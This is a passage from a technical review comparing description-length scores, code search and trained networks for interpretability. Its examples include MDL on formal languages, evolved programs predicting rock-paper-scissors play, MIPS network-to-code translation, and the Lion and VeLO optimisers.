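| Dyck-2 | 327 bits, 2.0% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 490 bits, 0.0% | 1,426 bits, 11.2% |
| Nested sums | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% | 635 bits, 0.1% | 1,553 bits, 5.1% |
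| Toy English | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% | 552 bits, 0.8% | 1,704 bits, 39.3% |

With a free architecture, L2 had much larger gaps than MDL on most languages. L2 ignores the number of units, so the search could add units with small weights to fit accidental patterns in the training strings. L1 did better than L2 on all six languages and had a gap of only 0.2% on a^n b^n. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture, the L2 gap vanished on two languages and shrank on two more, but it grew on the nested sums and on toy English. MDL's advantage therefore doesn't come only from limiting the number of units.

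The exact size of the large gaps means little. Under L2, the selected networks often gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur, which makes the code length infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10^−10, which gives a code length of about 33 bits for that symbol, and a different constant would have given different percentages. The toy English network selected under MDL also gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred when the architecture was free to vary.

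MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. On Dyck-2 with a free architecture, it selected a 327-bit network with a 2.0% gap, although the second experiment showed that a 490-bit network can match the perfect one. The smaller network's description is 163 bits shorter, while its encoding of the training strings is only about 9 bits longer. If that 9-bit difference grows in proportion to the data, MDL would select the 490-bit network given about 19 times as many strings. With too few strings, MDL can therefore favour a slightly wrong rule over the right one.

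The test gap is also a poor measure of length generalisation. Abudy and colleagues weight each test string by its probability, and strings of a^n b^n with n of at least 73 have a combined probability below one in 100 billion. A network that failed at n = 73, as the LSTM did, could therefore still have a test gap close to zero. The Dyck-2 test strings have at most ten symbols.

In a third experiment, they started gradient descent from perfect weights on the three languages where this was possible. They compared L1, L2 and no penalty, but had to leave out MDL. All three versions moved away from the perfect weights. On Dyck-1, the gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. The weights of the a^n b^n network grew from 274 bits to more than 5,500, but this was almost inevitable, since any gradient step turns simple fractions into ones that take more bits to encode.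 The experiment used only one penalty strength and one random seed. It shows that the usual objectives can damage a perfect solution, but not that gradient descent would do better with MDL.

All three experiments start from a perfect network, so they test whether a score preserves it, not whether a search can find it. *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence about search on a simpler task. Its networks store images and retrieve the stored image closest to a new one. The training images were noisy copies of up to ten digits. Without a limit on memory, the networks stored the copies. Under MDL, a search by random changes usually stored one nearly clean image per digit, even though it wasn't told how many digits there were. It was less reliable when the images were very noisy.

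### A version that gradient descent can train

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a description length that networks can be trained to minimize and that is close to the theoretical ideal, where a network's description is about as long as the shortest program for the function it computes. They prove that such scores exist for transformers. A large enough transformer can simulate any computer for a limited time, with the program stored in extra learned inputs. If the score adds one bit for each bit of that program, the best transformer compresses any dataset as well as the best program that runs within the same limits, up to a constant.

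Their trainable version builds on the noisy weights of Hinton and van Camp. It encodes the weights with a mixture of bell curves instead of a single one, an option Hinton and van Camp had also described. Large groups of weights share the same curves, which training can move. If half the weights in a group are −1 and half are 1, two narrow curves at those values reduce the code length to one bit per weight, less than a single broad curve would need.

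Shaw and colleagues tested this score on parity. They trained a small transformer with 42 layers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested it on strings of 21 to 40 bits. For comparison, they wrote a program that processes one bit per layer and flips a running answer at every 1, then converted it into weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
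|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | about 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Converted from a program | Description length | about 870 | 100% | 100% |

The right solution clearly has a better score, but training from random weights did not come close to finding it. A list of all the training labels would take at most 100,000 bits, and the description of the trained network is 28 times that long. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse than Adam, the optimiser used for the results in the table, and performed at chance on longer strings.

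To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy four bits. The bell curves merged into one broad curve early in training, which removed the reward for giving many weights the same value. The researchers did not exhaustively explore starting values for the curves, so a better procedure might prevent the merging.

The 2.8-million-bit figure may overstate how much information the network contains. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that codes based on noisy weights often give loose upper bounds. Prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues used to measure a model's complexity, gives much tighter ones. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess code length in prequential coding is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. But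 prequential coding evaluates a whole training run rather than one setting of the weights, so it is easier to use as a measurement than as a penalty.

Another option is to limit the precision of the weights. The objection to L2 depends on weights with many digits, and a network whose weights can take only a few evenly spaced values can't store information in extra digits. Musat's theorem links the smallest possible weights of such networks to Kolmogorov complexity. Musat also concludes that if the weight decay penalty grows with the logarithm of the total description length, the network with the lowest score compresses complex data almost as well as the best program does. Neither result shows that training will find such a network.

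### Changing the training data instead

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) obtained exact rules from gradient descent using an ordinary squared-error loss instead of description length, but with much more informative data. The network controls a marker on a grid of symbols that can grow without limit. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. It learns from recordings of an expert procedure that show every symbol read or written and every move, but not the expert's internal state.

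From 25 recordings of binary addition with numbers of up to three digits, the network learned to add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest that Papazov and colleagues tested. From 100 recordings of binary multiplication with numbers of up to five digits, it learned to multiply 1,000-digit numbers. Standard recurrent networks also generalised to far longer numbers in binary arithmetic when given the same recordings and grid. The researchers extracted exact rule tables from some of the trained networks and proved that these carry out the intended procedures for inputs of any length.

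A network trained with an ordinary loss can therefore learn a task exactly when the data show each step of the work. The a^n b^n networks had a harder task because they were trained only on finished strings and had to keep the count inside the network, where small errors add up. The grid stores such information as separate symbols, so the network only has to output the right action at each step.

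## Is searched code easier to inspect than trained weights?

Short programs found by code search are usually easier to inspect than networks that fit the same data, but being short doesn't by itself make a program readable. In the most thoroughly worked-out example, programs predicted how people play a game about as well as a neural network did, and researchers could see in the code how people might differ from language models. But a readable program can still be wrong about the process it describes.

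Inspection involves reading the object, predicting what it will do in a new case, editing it and testing the edit. Testing is about equally easy for code and weights, since anyone can run either, but the other steps differ. The program "sum(x)%2" computes parity, and a reader can see at once what it will do on a string of a million bits. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes it compute the remainder after division by three. Making the same change in the seven-unit parity network requires working out that the output weights should be 1, 0, −3, 3, 0, −3 and 3, and the result still handles only seven bits. A trained network would rarely have weights this tidy.

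### Predicting moves in rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 computer opponents. Seven opponents mostly followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the player's previous move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them. Each game had 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Wang and colleagues also had four language models from 2025 play the same opponents and collected 90,000 choices from each.

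Each candidate program is a Python function. It takes both players' latest moves, the reward and a memory, and returns an updated memory and a score for each possible next move. It can also use up to ten adjustable numbers. A language model edits the code in an outer loop, and gradient descent fits the numbers to the recorded games in an inner loop. The programs are therefore partly trained, but they have far fewer adjustable numbers than a small recurrent network, which has hundreds or thousands.

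The search had two goals. One was a good fit, measured by the typical (geometric mean) probability that a program gives to the moves players actually made. Guessing scores 1/3. The other was low Halstead effort, a rule of thumb from software engineering for how much work it takes to understand a program. It depends only on counts of operators (such as + or a function call) and operands (variables and constants). If N1 and N2 are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n1 and n2 the numbers of different ones, then

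volume V = (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)

difficulty D = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)

effort E = D × V

In "sum(x)%2" the operators are "sum" and "%" and the operands are x and 2, so the volume V is 8, the difficulty D is 1 and the effort E is 8. The volume resembles a description length, because it is the number of bits needed to pick each symbol from the program's own vocabulary. But it doesn't depend on how many digits a constant has, so the fitted numbers add almost nothing to it. Replacing every variable name with a random string also leaves the effort unchanged.

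Simplicity and fit conflict, so AlphaEvolve returned programs ranging from simple ones that fit poorly to complex ones that fit well. Wang and colleagues compared the best-fitting programs with a recurrent neural network, for which they tried many sizes and learning rates. On the human data, the programs and the network did about equally well. On the data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, the programs did better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting by the network. The programs also beat a standard model from behavioural game theory on every dataset. The scores for both the programs and the network are the best of three runs on held-out games, so they are probably slightly optimistic.

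To select a program to read, Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one that scored within 0.005 of the best. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose chosen program scored 0.491, that margin is about 0.015 bits per choice, or 1,300 bits over all 90,000 choices. Under MDL, saving that much would justify up to 1,300 bits of extra code, so this rule can favour short programs more strongly than MDL would.

### What the simplest good program contains

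The program for people fits on one page. It remembers 33 numbers and works as follows:

1. A table holds 27 values, one for each combination of the player's previous move, the opponent's move and the player's next move. Three more numbers track how often the opponent has recently played each move, and another three record the player's own last move.
2. After each round, the program converts the win, loss or tie into a fitted value and compares it with what the table predicted. It moves the prediction towards the result, at one rate for good surprises and another for bad ones, while older values fade.
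3. It updates the record of the opponent's moves, and does so faster after results with a large fitted value.
4. It uses the table and the record of the opponent's moves to score the possible next moves, then adds a bonus for "stickiness". After a large surprise, it brings the scores closer together, so its predictions become less certain.

The ten fitted numbers are the values of a win, a loss and a tie, the two learning rates, the fading rate, the size of the bonus, the speed of the opponent record, and two numbers that control how decisive the scores are.

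The main finding came from comparing this program with those for the language models:

| Player | Values in the table | What the program tracks about the opponent | Learns from moves not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | How often each move occurs | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | How often each move occurs | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 27 | How often each move follows each other move | Yes |
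| GPT 5.1 | 27 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | Yes |

The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the opponents' patterns sooner, while GPT OSS 120B did worse than people. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win because they track the opponent in more detail. The programs fit this explanation, but they also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to put the larger opponent model into the program that models people and see how its play changes.

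Readers can also use the code to answer questions that Wang and colleagues did not raise. The program for people recognises a win by checking whether the reward equals exactly 0.3, and a loss by checking for −0.1 (the game's points divided by ten). It treats everything else as a tie. If someone multiplied the points by ten without rescaling them, the program would treat every win and loss as a tie. One could fix this by checking whether the reward is positive or negative, then run both versions on the same games. Wang and colleagues tested larger payoffs, but with the Gemini 2.5 Flash program, which has no such check. Its score fell from 0.491 to 0.462.

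The stickiness bonus shows why reading the names in a program isn't enough. Wang and colleagues describe it as a bias towards repeating the player's last move, but the printed code applies it to the move before that, because the program reads the move from memory before storing the latest one. The code also allows the bonus to be negative, which would make it a bias against that move, and a reader can't tell which it is without the fitted value. Still, a reader can find both problems in a few minutes, which would be much harder in a recurrent network.

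### Readable but possibly wrong

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses and do not claim that they show how people or language models choose their moves. Reading a program that imitates Gemini can suggest what to look for inside the model, but the program may be an inaccurate guide wherever the two behave differently.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues used an earlier version of this method, based on FunSearch, to evolve programs that predicted how people, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. The programs outperformed the best existing handmade models for all three species. The search selected programs mainly for predictive accuracy. *Automated discovery of interpretable cognitive programs underlying reward-guided behavior* (2025), a conference summary by the same group, reports that some of the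 programs were hard to parse, while others gave insight.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) give an example in which editing programs corrected a first reading of them. In one of their tasks, people choose repeatedly among four options and receive between 1 and 100 points each time. On first reading, the discovered programs seemed to adjust the chosen option's value a little after each reward, as standard theories assume. The researchers then tried removing or simplifying parts of the programs and found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked equally well.

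In these programs, each reward also raises the values of the options that the person did not choose. The simpler rule therefore makes the unusual prediction that a high reward on the latest turn should make people repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier turns should make them switch. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found this pattern. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the program predicted a pattern that the researchers had not looked for.

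Behaviour is often not enough to identify a single program. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied people's wrong answers to the ARC grid puzzles. A language model proposed edits to a correct program for each puzzle, and the researchers kept the versions that exactly reproduced a person's wrong answer. These programs reproduced 49% of the 7,402 wrong attempts they considered. Among the distinct wrong answers they could reproduce, the median number of matching programs was two. In one case, replacing the rule "find the least common colour" with a fixed colour gave the same wrong grid whether or not the program also had a second change.

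Because these explanations are programs, LeGris and colleagues could run them on the examples people had seen. About 21% of the reproduced errors matched rules that worked on some but not all of the examples. One such program picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works on the first two examples but fails on the third. This suggests that some people settled on a rule before checking all the examples, but LeGris and colleagues don't claim to describe the steps anyone took to reach a rule.

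Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) warn in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that a search for good fit can also produce models that use information the person being modelled did not yet have. In Python, "data[-1]" means the last item in a list, so a model that uses it to predict the first choice may be reading the final result of the experiment. A reader could easily miss this. Kwon and colleagues therefore corrupt the later data and check that earlier predictions stay the same. They also remove redundant parameters, since one can't interpret a fitted learning rate if another number can compensate for any change in it. The resulting models still scored better on average than standard ones on tests of planning, learning and memory.

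### Are shorter programs easier to read?

Kasenberg and colleagues first searched for programs based on fit alone, using five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. The programs predicted choices about as well as recurrent networks, with an average difference of 0.05 percentage points. But they had almost 13 times the Halstead effort of the handmade models, and the researchers describe them as repetitive and overwhelmingly long.

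A second search simplified these programs but did not let their fit fall below a set floor. The floors kept 90%, 75% or 50% of the improvement over the handmade model:

| Improvement kept, at least | Halstead effort, relative to the best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
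| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

Simpler programs were easier to read but somewhat less accurate. The simplest had about 60% of the handmade models' effort, yet 54 of the 58 discovered programs fitted significantly better than those models. But the readability ratings are the researchers' own impressions of their programs. They are experts in this field, and the programs use its standard vocabulary, so other readers might find the code harder to read.

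Kasenberg and colleagues also did not rely on low Halstead effort alone to make their programs readable. After the search, they had a language model rewrite each simplified program with better names, comments and numbered sections, then checked that the old and new versions gave the same outputs on random inputs. Comments make a file longer without changing its Halstead effort, so the effort score can't measure this improvement in readability, and a limit on file length would discourage it.

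At the extreme, shortness makes a program harder to read. Suppose p is the shortest program for some data. If p had a much shorter description, a program that unpacked that description into p and ran it would produce the same data and be shorter than p. So p can't be compressed by more than a constant number of bits. Any repeated pattern that might help a reader recognise its parts would make it compressible, and informative names and comments would take up extra bits. The shortest Turing machine that predicts a large body of data could therefore be as hard to understand as a neural network.

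This doesn't conflict with what Kasenberg and colleagues found, because their programs started out far longer than necessary. Removing repeated and useless code from a bloated program makes it easier to read. When a program is already close to its minimum length, shortening it further may remove only things that help the reader.

### Turning a trained network into code

Instead of searching for code directly, one can train a network and then translate it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks that read and write lists of bits or whole numbers. Their method, called MIPS, has four steps:

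1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes. Many settings of the weights are equivalent, because one can stretch or rotate the network's internal state if the other weights compensate. MIPS looks for a version with many zeros and ones, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It converts the internal states into bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
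4. The network is now a set of lookup tables. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables and puts them into a Python loop.

The last step is itself a small program search that favors short code. But it works on the steps inside the network, so its targets are much simpler than those of a search that uses only the final outputs.

When applied to a network trained to add binary numbers, MIPS recovered the method taught in school, with one variable for the carried digit. Michaud and colleagues then used a proof checker to confirm that the resulting program works for binary numbers of any length. Testing the network could not have established this, because tests cover only some inputs.

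MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, and 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved were ones that GPT-4 Turbo missed. But Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the networks that had the right answer. Its results varied a great deal with the type of task:

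| Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|
| Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | 6 of 6 |
| Repeat the number from 1 to 5 steps earlier | 5 of 5 |
| Add numbers written in base 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Most frequent number so far | 0 of 3 |

Many of the failures involve rules that take only a line or two of Python. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. Sometimes the internal states were slightly too noisy, so a few entries in a lookup table were wrong and no short formula could match the table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network used continuous quantities that don't correspond to whole numbers. This method can therefore fail to extract a short program even from a network that computes a simple function perfectly.

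Two programs from this study have the same number of lines, but one is much easier to read. Both come from a network that adds up the last five numbers, and both use five variables, a to e, with one line for each. In the version with simplified weights, each variable takes the value of the one before it, and the output is a + b + c + d + e. Without the simplification, a typical line sets the new value of b to b − c − d − e + x + 480. The two give the same answers, but few people would guess what the second does. Halstead effort does reflect the difference, at about 130 for the first version and 540 for the second, counting only the lines that update the variables and calculate the output.

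More recently, Papazov and colleagues extracted exact rules from some of their grid-based arithmetic networks, which were designed to work in separate steps.

### How much depends on the names?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) argues that code and diagrams look readable mainly because people have labelled them. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The calculations would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if the diagram described how temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean knowing what the internal parts of a model correspond to in the world, so someone has to check that a variable called "tree" really tracks trees, just as they would for a neuron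 that responds to trees.

He adds that labels can do harm by making people think they understand a model when they don't. The name "stickiness bonus" could mislead people this way. A language model chose it, presumably because such biases are common in the psychology literature, and an inaccurate name would affect neither the fit to the data nor the Halstead score. Many ordinary software bugs similarly involve a variable that no longer matches its name.

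But labels can't explain why one of the two programs for adding five numbers is so much clearer than the other, since both call their variables a to e. A reader can also recognise a method without any labels, as researchers did when they found cosines inside the network for modular addition. These examples show that the structure of a computation can be clear without labels, but not that anyone could work out what its parts refer to, because in both cases readers already knew what the inputs meant. If we removed every name from the rock-paper-scissors program for people, we could still work out that three of its numbers track the opponent's moves, because we know which input is the opponent's move. We would have no such starting point with a program that took in millions of pixels.

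Some of the advantage of searched code may come from being small rather than from being code. In a reply to Wentworth's post, one reader agreed with its main point but called the title too strong. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) reports that networks with one to four units predicted the choices of people and animals well and were small enough to interpret.

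Large programs can still be manageable if people have organised them well. No single person understands every part of a modern game engine, but its engineers can find, change and test the part that handles collisions. They can do this because they divided the engine into parts with limited connections. A search that scores programs only on fit and length does not favour such divisions unless they also make the program shorter.

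### World models built to be read

Some researchers hope that searched code will be easier to inspect than trained weights. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) proposes to build a world model, which is an AI system's internal description of how the world works, in a language people can read, such as Python. The method is to compress a large and varied body of data into the shortest description in that language. The aim is for people to be able to study the model like a vast codebase combined with a physics textbook.

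The proposal is based on the idea that the world has parts within parts, such as cells, organs and bodies, and that the shortest description would follow this structure. Anything several parts share would appear only once, at a higher level. People seem to understand complicated things in a similar way, one level at a time. In the proposal, this is evidence that such a description can exist.

Searched code could still be hard to inspect if Python is a poor language for describing the world. The shortest description might then begin by defining a better language, which people might not understand, and use it for everything else. Under the proposal, though, that definition must itself be short in Python. A definition that relied on a large neural network would be long, because every weight would count towards its length. A shorter one would build up new concepts in small steps that a reader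 could follow.

This answer assumes that a language with a short definition is also easy to read, which isn't always so. An interpreter for a minimal programming language can take only a few lines of Python, yet programs in such languages are notoriously hard to follow. The proposal lists "code-golfing", the practice of shortening code by any trick available, as an expected problem that practical adjustments might reduce. It has several unsolved parts and includes no working system that could test whether compression produces readable concepts.

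A stricter approach is to write part of the model by hand. For example, we could write a chemistry simulator and search only for a starting arrangement of atoms and the rules that turn the simulated world into observations. The aim is to make objects such as diamonds easy to find, since we know what every number in the simulator means. But a powerful search could arrange the simulated atoms into a computer that runs a different model of the world. That model might even predict better, since it could skip details that the simulator has to calculate. Every number would still describe an atom, but we could no longer find out what the model predicts about diamonds by checking where the atoms are.

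To prevent this, the fixed structure has to rule out the unintended uses. Convolutional layers in image networks, for example, apply the same weights at every position, so they always respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. This is true whatever the training data, but it doesn't determine which patterns the layers detect. A readable world model would need much broader restrictions, which could prevent the search from finding the most accurate model.

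## How readable are the learning algorithms that code search has found?

Lion, the best-known optimiser to come out of code search, fits in six lines. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights.) The search returned 21 lines, which an automatic check and then the researchers cut down. Other groups have trained neural networks to act as optimisers, so we can compare code and weights as ways of storing a learning algorithm. Researchers have proved theorems about Lion and edited it, but they know much less about how these trained optimisers work.

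### The search behind Lion

Lion's forerunner, AutoML-Zero (Esteban Real and colleagues, 2020), searched over every component of a machine-learning method but tested the results only on toy tasks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimiser and wanted one that would work on large networks.

Each candidate is a function that runs once per training step. It takes the weights, their gradients, the learning rate and two variables for storing history, and returns the change to the weights and new values for the two variables. The body is a list of assignments, each applying one of 43 mathematical functions. The list can be any length, but it can't contain loops or conditions, which had brought no benefit in early trials.

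By one estimate, there are about 5 × 10^28 programs of nine statements, if each statement has two arguments and there are six variables to choose from. Very few of them work well. The best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW, the standard optimiser, so the search started from a nine-statement version of AdamW. In each cycle it picked two programs at random from a pool of 1,000 and copied the better one. It then changed, inserted or deleted one statement in the copy, which replaced the oldest program in the pool.

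Each program was scored by the validation performance of a tiny network trained with it for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The program's length did not affect its score. By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a typical program did nothing, as usually happens in genetic programming. Chen and colleagues allowed this bloat on purpose because a mutation changes only one statement, so a larger change may have to pass through stages in which some statements are useless.

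One of the two filters that made the search workable traced each program without doing its arithmetic. This exposed errors, useless statements and programs equivalent to earlier ones. Late in a search, almost 90% of the valid candidates duplicated earlier programs and didn't need to be run.

The second filter dealt with overfitting. Programs often kept improving on the tiny networks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger, and in half of 50 runs this began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline. The whole search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on a single TPU, Google's AI chip.

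### From 21 statements to six

The published programs show how the length changed at each stage:

| Version | Statements | Different functions | Numeric constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, as the search received it | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Raw result of the search | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| After automatic removal of useless statements | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Lion, after simplification by people | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Eight of the 21 raw statements have no effect on the output. One of them subtracts a variable from itself, and nothing uses the result. The automatic check found all eight but missed a useless hyperbolic cosine, because it covers only one training step at a time. The program stores that value for the next step, which overwrites it without using it.

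People made the remaining simplifications. They deleted a clipping operation and an arcsine after finding that the results were no worse without them. They also noticed that three statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which gives the number's sign. The search language already had a sign function, and the raw program called it on one of its useless lines. The longer version probably comes from AdamW, which divides an average of the gradients by the square root of an average of their squares.

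The final rule for a weight w with gradient g is

c = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λ × w)

m ← 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here m is the momentum, a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose m is −0.01 and the new gradient is 0.2. Then c is 0.011, its sign is +1, and, apart from the decay, the weight goes down by η. If the gradient were 0.002 instead, c would be −0.0088 and the weight would go up by η, again apart from the decay.

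One step in simplifying the raw program into Lion was not exact. The raw program updated its momentum in two stages, with constants of 0.9 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues round these to about 0.9 and 1.1 and replace them with their product, 0.99. The product of the actual constants is 0.998, so the raw program averages over more than 500 steps, while the published Lion averages over about 100. A reader can find this difference by multiplying the two constants, which would not be possible if the rule were stored as a million weights.

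The searches also produced other good programs. Chen and colleagues chose Lion for its performance, low memory use and simplicity, so they favoured short code even before they began to edit it.

### What people could do with six lines

Some of Lion's practical properties follow from the rule. Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two, which cut the number of chips needed to train one image model from 16 to 8. Apart from decay, every weight moves by exactly η at each step. These steps are usually larger than AdamW's, so Lion needs a smaller learning rate and a larger λ to keep the same effective decay.

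The sign function may also make Lion sensitive to noise. When c is close to zero, a little noise in the gradient can flip the sign of c, and the weight then takes a full step the wrong way. Larger batches have less noise, so Lion should work better with them. In Chen and colleagues' tests on an image model, the best batch size was 4,096 for Lion and 256 for AdamW.

According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), other researchers proved in 2024 that Lion solves a slightly different problem from the one its users set, because it minimises the loss subject to the condition that no weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute value. This limit comes from the second line of the rule. If w is above 1/λ, then λ × w is greater than 1, and the sign can subtract at most 1 from it, so the bracket is positive and the weight shrinks whatever the gradient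 is. Chen and colleagues used λ = 10 for one image model, which pulls every weight into the range from −0.1 to 0.1.

*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) adds a guarantee on how fast Lion converges. Its bound on the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. Stochastic gradient descent has the same rate, so the theorem shows that Lion is safe to use but not that it is the better choice.

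The proofs have also helped people to edit the rule. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) decays a weight only when the momentum is already moving it towards zero. The proof about Lion had relied on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can't increase during training if the steps are small enough. The paper derives a new one for the edited rule, without the term that caused the 1/λ limit. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the same theory to Muon, a newer, human-designed optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between Lion and Muon steps and proves that the combination converges.

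None of this explains why Lion sometimes trains better networks than AdamW. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sign function adds noise, which discourages overfitting. As evidence, they report that an image model trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. When they replaced both 0.9 and 0.99 with a single averaging constant, another image model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%, so the second constant matters. They think it lets old gradients influence Lion's updates for longer while still giving weight to the latest one. That is plausible, but reading the code could only suggest the experiment, and the evidence came from training networks with and without the second constant.

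### How Lion has fared

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Lion matched or beat AdamW on most tasks, and Google put it into production for a model that predicts clicks on search adverts. On their largest language dataset, though, using Lion instead of AdamW made no difference to how well models predicted text.

Independent results for Lion are mixed. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 language models to compare 11 optimisers. Lion did poorly with small batches and improved greatly with larger ones, as its sign function would suggest. With batches of 262,000 tokens, it was in a group just behind the top two, AdEMAMix and MARS, which also led on the largest models (720 million weights).

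More recent work on large models has concentrated on Muon and SOAP, optimisers that use the matrix structure of the weights. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), both consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of weights, but the study did not include Lion. The search that found Lion could hardly have found either, because its 43 functions did not include matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured optimisers similar to existing ones.

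### Optimisers made of weights

VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) does the same job as Lion, but it consists of two kinds of neural network. A tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, calculates the change to every weight. A recurrent network with 512 units sets the tiny network's weights separately for each weight matrix in the model being trained. The recurrent network's inputs are the current loss, the fraction of training completed, and statistics about the weights and gradients. Its recurrent connections alone have over a million weights (4 × 512²).

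Metz and colleagues trained VeLO on a huge variety of small learning tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months. The search for Lion used around one-fortieth as many, though the chips were not all of the same generation. Without any tuning, VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. However, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps training will take. It also did not find VeLO faster than its competitors on a separate benchmark.

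People can tell from reading VeLO's architecture and list of inputs that, for example, it could learn to take smaller steps near the end of training. But they need experiments to find out whether it does, and by how much. Metz and colleagues warn that the loss may plateau or even rise during a run that ends well, which they explain by saying that they rewarded VeLO only for the final loss. This explains the behaviour in general terms, but it doesn't let anyone predict when the loss will rise, and it is based on how they trained VeLO, not on an analysis of its weights.

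*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its learning rule is also a network, called a meta-network. A population of agents learned to play Atari games under this rule, and the method repeatedly estimated how a small change to the meta-network would improve their learning. According to a commentary by Lehman (2025), the rule beat a number of human-designed algorithms on the games used to develop it and on some unfamiliar tasks.

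Under this rule, agents learn to make predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carried information about events in the near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its next action. This shows what kind of information the rule uses, but it doesn't give the rule itself in a form that someone could write down, prove things about or edit one term at a time. Lehman adds that the rule came from a long series of small improvements based on test results, so the researchers had no chain of reasoning to report.

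Researchers have turned at least one learned rule into a formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* trained a network to supply one part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a penalty on changing the agent's behaviour too much in one update. The researchers then analysed the trained network and used the results to write a new algorithm in closed form. It helped that the network's inputs were all calculated from two quantities: how much more or less likely an action has become, and how much better than expected it turned out. With only two quantities, the function the network learned can be plotted and its shape examined.

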